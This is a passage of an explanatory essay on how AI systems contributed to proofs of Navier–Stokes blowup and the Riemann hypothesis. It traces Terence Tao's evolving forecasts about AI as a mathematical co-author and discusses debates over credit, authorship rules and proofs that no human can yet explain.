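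Alpöge and Buckmaster then produced a proof that blowup can also happen in the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. In October, Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) had already listed a "forced" blowup, in which such a force does act, among formalised theorems. Tao described the new paper as technically readable and its strategy as broadly clear. The strategy is to compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. The paper still needed work to count as a professionally written proof.

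The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. After a very early look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. He expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it, but was glad there was at least a human author to talk to.

The order reflects how much a reader can learn from each proof and what questions its authors could answer. It doesn't reflect certainty, since Lean had checked all three. The Euler paper is the best evidence that a collaboration with AI can produce mathematics that people can use in the normal way, though three human experts wrote it.

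In an opposite case the same day, a mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that was meant to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The draft was readable but had no certificate. Torres recounts that an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after the posting, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

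### Missing failures and divided credit

Most of these cases became known because they succeeded. OpenAI reported a total of 4,000 problems for its October release but published the prompts for only ten of the results. In September, it had tried its model on the six open Millennium problems and a few others, and announced a solution to one Millennium problem. Alpöge wrote a longer account of the confusion in his work with Claude, but published a short timeline instead after a colleague advised him to get to the point. According to Quanta Magazine, about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and the magazine thinks the true share is higher. The reliability test depends on how many hours people lost on suggestions that led nowhere, but such disclosures rarely include that figure.

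Credit is just as hard to establish. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on problems related to Navier–Stokes for almost a year, with extensive help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it began its own attempt after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. Its agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's complaint that he asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and got no answer. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data and has denied all allegations, according to *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026).

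Even if none of those drafts reached the model, the rumour itself was useful to OpenAI, because it indicated that a problem open for about 90 years might now be solvable. Lean files do not record that kind of contribution. OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write a paper about its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author, because he worked for a competitor.

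## Tao's later judgements and the rules on authorship

Tao has returned to his prediction several times since 2023, usually in weaker terms than the original. Yet AI has twice passed a limit he described only weeks earlier. Meanwhile, mathematicians and AI companies have had to decide whose name goes on a proof that an AI found.

### From graduate student to junior co-author

In September 2024 Tao tested an OpenAI model on difficult mathematical problems. He compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026). An adviser normally sets the direction for such a student and checks the work, so the model was still some way from being a trustworthy co-author.

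On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025, Tao recalled predicting in print that by 2026 there would be collaborations with AI on "actual research-level papers". Fridman took this to mean published ideas that AI had partly generated. "Maybe not the ideas," Tao replied, "but at least some of the computations, the verifications." He added that this had already happened.

This version is much easier to satisfy than the one from 2023. It omits the word "trustworthy", describes a looser kind of collaboration than co-authorship, and doesn't mention other fields. Computer algebra packages do computations and Lean does verifications, but nobody lists either as an author. This version could therefore come true without AI passing the contribution test. Tao was speaking from memory in a long conversation, though, so the omissions may not have been deliberate.

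His experience at the time gave him reason to be modest. He had asked a model to solve a problem whose solution he already knew, using a technique he suggested. The model would start on that technique and then return to the one it had tried before. Tao eventually forced it to produce the proof he wanted, but he had to check its output and argue with it about errors. He found this "more exhausting than doing it unassisted", so the model failed the reliability test. He praised smaller kinds of help. Once, after he had written out the first of three cases in a proof, autocomplete correctly suggested the second and saved him five or ten minutes of typing.

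By February 2026 Tao was more positive. He told The Atlantic that his schedule had been "almost exactly" right and compared AI to a junior co-author. He was again using the most demanding word of his prediction, "co-author", but now qualified it with "junior". He also complained that AI cannot rate its own confidence. A junior colleague who is unsure about a lemma can say so, and the others can check that lemma first. Without such a warning, they have to check everything with equal care.

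The next month Tao told a conference that current models were "ready for primetime", as Nicholson (2026) reports in *Terence Tao*. He was using AI to search the literature, write code, draw figures and test whether an approach was worth pursuing. Literature searches that had taken hours or weeks now took minutes, a large change from the invented references he had described nine months earlier. Because he now lost so little by trying a bad idea, he could try "crazier things". According to OpenAI, he still regarded the models as useful assistants rather than peers. The report of his praise also comes from OpenAI, which clearly had more interest in publicising it than his reservation.

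On the Dwarkesh Podcast that March, Tao also predicted that combinations of humans and AI would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer". He said AI was very good at some things but "really terrible at others", according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya.

### Less need for an expert user

Some of this soon became outdated. Tao had planned to give a public lecture called "Machine Assisted Proof" at Caltech in May 2026. He gave it in October, after significantly changing and renaming it, as Tao (2026) explains in *Math 2.0*.

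In his slides, Tao wrote that people could now solve many open problems with AI in relatively little time, and that increasingly often the person prompting it needed no special expertise. This goes beyond the 2023 prediction, which included the condition "when used properly". That condition had seemed to require someone who could pick the one good suggestion out of eight, as Tao did with GPT-4, but for some problems the proof can now be found without such a person.

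Tao also stressed that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved, even with massive computing power. He called AI's abilities "extremely jagged" and explained why mathematics had been easier for it than most other work. People broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, software can check one, and finding one requires no physical experiment. AI can also learn from a large digital literature. AI companies therefore put mathematics ahead of applications that lack one or more of these advantages.

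That explanation weakens the part of the prediction about "many other fields". By October 2026 Tao was describing AI as inadequate at tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data available. Many fields consist largely of such tasks.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Tao's short-term forecasts, by contrast, were too pessimistic. In June 2025 he discussed a proposal for an official AI Olympiad with the same problems, time limits and judges as the human contest. He said it would not happen that summer because the systems weren't good enough in the time allowed.

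His reason was that training requires grading billions of attempts. Software can grade numerical answers and Lean proofs, but proofs in ordinary language need human graders, and no company could hire enough of them. Google and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores the next month with proofs in ordinary language, so they had evidently found a way around this obstacle.

In the same conversation, Tao called problems like the Riemann hypothesis "so far out of reach". He thought a breakthrough would first have to come in another area of mathematics, and someone would then have to recognise that it applied to this problem. The neuroscientist Tony Zador reports two later remarks in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. In March 2026, Tao said such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. In October, he said on a podcast that AI still couldn't touch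 the Riemann hypothesis, and that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Five weeks later, Alpöge announced the proof he had found with Claude.

Tao may have been right about what was missing but wrong about whether current AI could help supply it. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics. But it does seem to connect many existing kinds. Zador sorted the steps of five proofs written in Lean into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. This is rough evidence, because Zador is not a mathematician and the sorting was automatic, based on the names of files and results.

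Other experts were surprised too. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University works on formal proof and has followed the subject for years. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) recalls telling audiences as recently as January 2026 that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. By November he was saying that AI had "suddenly" become very good at proving theorems.

Tao's three-year forecast has held up better than his forecasts for the next few weeks or months. This may be because he was judging a general direction in 2023, but later reasoned from particular obstacles and assumed they would last. However, two conspicuous misses are too few to establish a pattern, and people are more likely to remember a forecast that a famous result contradicts.

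### What other mathematicians report

When Tao said "maybe not the ideas" in 2025, he excluded the part of a collaboration that many people would consider most important. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, thinks AI now provides ideas too. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Sahai (2026) writes that the systems he has worked with "are already producing beautiful new ideas". He distinguishes these ideas from impressive calculations and from arguments that a strong researcher would already understand.

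Another guest on the blog, the number theorist Frank Calegari, is just as clear that AI can contribute to mathematics but much harsher about how it does so. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) calls AI "undeniably capable" of groundbreaking work across many areas. But he describes OpenAI's October papers as "atrociously written", says they violate mathematicians' expectations about attribution, and notes that some are wrong. He adds that they made very little progress on the general problems of the Langlands program, one of the areas the Riemann proof would draw on a few weeks later.

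Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are more optimistic about AI's reliability. In an essay that McBurnett (2026) quotes in *After the heroes*, they call the best models "already highly effective at detecting" errors and gaps in the existing literature. Etingof discloses that he has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, and says his views predate that work. If he and Gerovitch are right, AI could take over much of the checking that makes it tiring to work with. But a model that can find errors in other people's papers may still miss its own, and NVIDIA's Olympiad system had missed flaws in two of its proofs.

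### Whose name goes on the paper

The formal rules are stricter than any of these mathematicians' views. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot be listed as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. At most journals, AI therefore cannot be a co-author, however good its mathematics is.

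Mathematicians reached a similar position in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and thousands of mathematicians have signed it. The signatories hold that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Under the declaration, authors who use AI in a published paper are solely responsible for its correctness and for the completeness of its citations. The declaration also suggests that mathematical organisations could require a human description of the central arguments that an automated tool has found.

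Responsibility is easier to assign in this way than credit. A person can agree to answer for a proof they did not find, but cannot honestly claim its ideas as their own. Gowers, for example, would credit no human with the unit distance result. The declaration states that "collective human labor" lies behind such a result, which is true but does not help a hiring committee compare two candidates.

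David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship traditionally "bundled together a lot of things". An author had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for the work, would be embarrassed by a mistake in it, and could answer further questions. Other people also judged the author's ability by it. Holmes thinks an LLM cannot fill all of these roles. It can clearly have the idea and write the text in some cases, and it can answer questions with varying success. But it has no career to damage, and a reader who finds an error cannot hold it to account.

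The leading companies have divided the bundle in different ways. OpenAI has put only its own name on its mathematical results since May. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher there, explained that the unit distance result was an achievement of the whole company, and that it would be wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel". Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. Google DeepMind still follows the traditional practice, and dozens of its researchers signed a paper in *Science* in October alongside academic co-authors. There has also been a compromise in physics. In February 2026 four theorists listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe in *What does generative AI mean for science?*

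Anthropic's practice comes closest to the literal wording of Tao's prediction. But a company can put any name on a document it publishes itself, so the byline is weak evidence that mathematicians accept Claude as an author.

About a decade before the Equational Theories Project, Tao took part in the Polymath projects, in which volunteers solved problems together online and published under the invented name D. H. J. Polymath. Participants could not use the papers in applications for tenure because the shared name gave them no formal credit. People also tended to name each project after its most famous member and forget the rest. In the Equational Theories Project, all of the roughly 50 contributors were authors, and each ticked boxes in a table with about a dozen kinds of contribution, such as coding or providing computing power.

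A table like that could record what an AI did without making it responsible for the paper. Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, already separates some of these roles. A person must take responsibility for each submission, often under the words "Contributed by", and must disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

Such systems depend on authors being honest about their use of AI, and Johannes Schmitt, another of the declaration's authors, told Quanta Magazine that some conceal it. He has seen people publish long technical manuscripts outside their own field that show typical signs of bad AI writing and do not mention AI. Tao wants to avoid covert use "at all costs". He disclosed that, for his own essay on the subject, he had used AI to search the literature, generate diagrams, autocomplete text and turn his slides into a paper.

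### Should mathematicians accept a proof that nobody can explain?

That essay grew out of Tao's lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. Tao assumes for the sake of argument that AI will be able to do much of research mathematics, and asks what mathematicians want when they set out to solve a problem. His answer has five stages. Somebody must find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians must then digest and accept it, and finally work it into the standard theory of the field, often with a better proof. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable.

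In the past, a person who completed the first stage had usually made progress on the others, because finding a proof required understanding it. Mathematicians could therefore reward proofs and get understanding as well. AI greatly speeds up the first two stages, so proofs may accumulate faster than people can absorb them, a problem Tao calls "proof indigestion".

Better writing by AI would help only up to a point. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave signs of what they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. A text that presents every step with equal polish can be hard to learn from even if it is easy to read. Tao came to understand how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers.

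Tao derives from this a rule of thumb that authors should not publish a result unless they can show they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper attribution. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it. He also warned that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain.

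Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about three months after the essay. Alpöge had not mastered all the theory behind it and probably could not have given the talk that Tao requires. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

There is still a good case for accepting such a proof. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, separates the truth of a result from the human work of understanding it. In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), she expects the theorems in OpenAI's manuscripts to be true, but leaves open whether the manuscripts contain proofs that give people any insight. Mathematicians have long proved theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems now hold whether or not anyone can explain why.

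Alpöge's decision to release the code before he could explain the proof also let other people start digesting it. McBurnett lists what they did in the first ten days. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the 17 million lines of Lean to about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo, published a 265-page exposition that several AI models had written under his direction. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State used Claude to produce a 73-page account that lists the steps accepted on trust. The company Axiom extended the method to whole families of number systems, although its result still depended on three published theorems that nobody had yet formalised for it.

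The best argument for Tao's rule is that if a Lean certificate earned full credit, an ambitious researcher would have little reason to spend months explaining one proof when an AI could produce another. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, addresses the same problem in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He proposes that a new and compelling explanation should earn academic credit similar to what a new proof has earned in the past.

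These positions conflict only if "publish" covers every kind of release. Mathematicians can put verified code online, say how much of it they understand, and let others rely on the theorem. A journal can still decline to treat the work as a finished paper until someone can give a talk on it. On this reading, Tao's rule governs credit and publication and does not affect whether the theorem is true.

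The rule also lets AI do much of the work in the later stages. Rubinstein's AI-written exposition counts towards an explanation, provided that a human reader understands the proof well enough to present it and answer questions about it. Until then, Tao would call the proof incomplete, even if an AI could explain it well.
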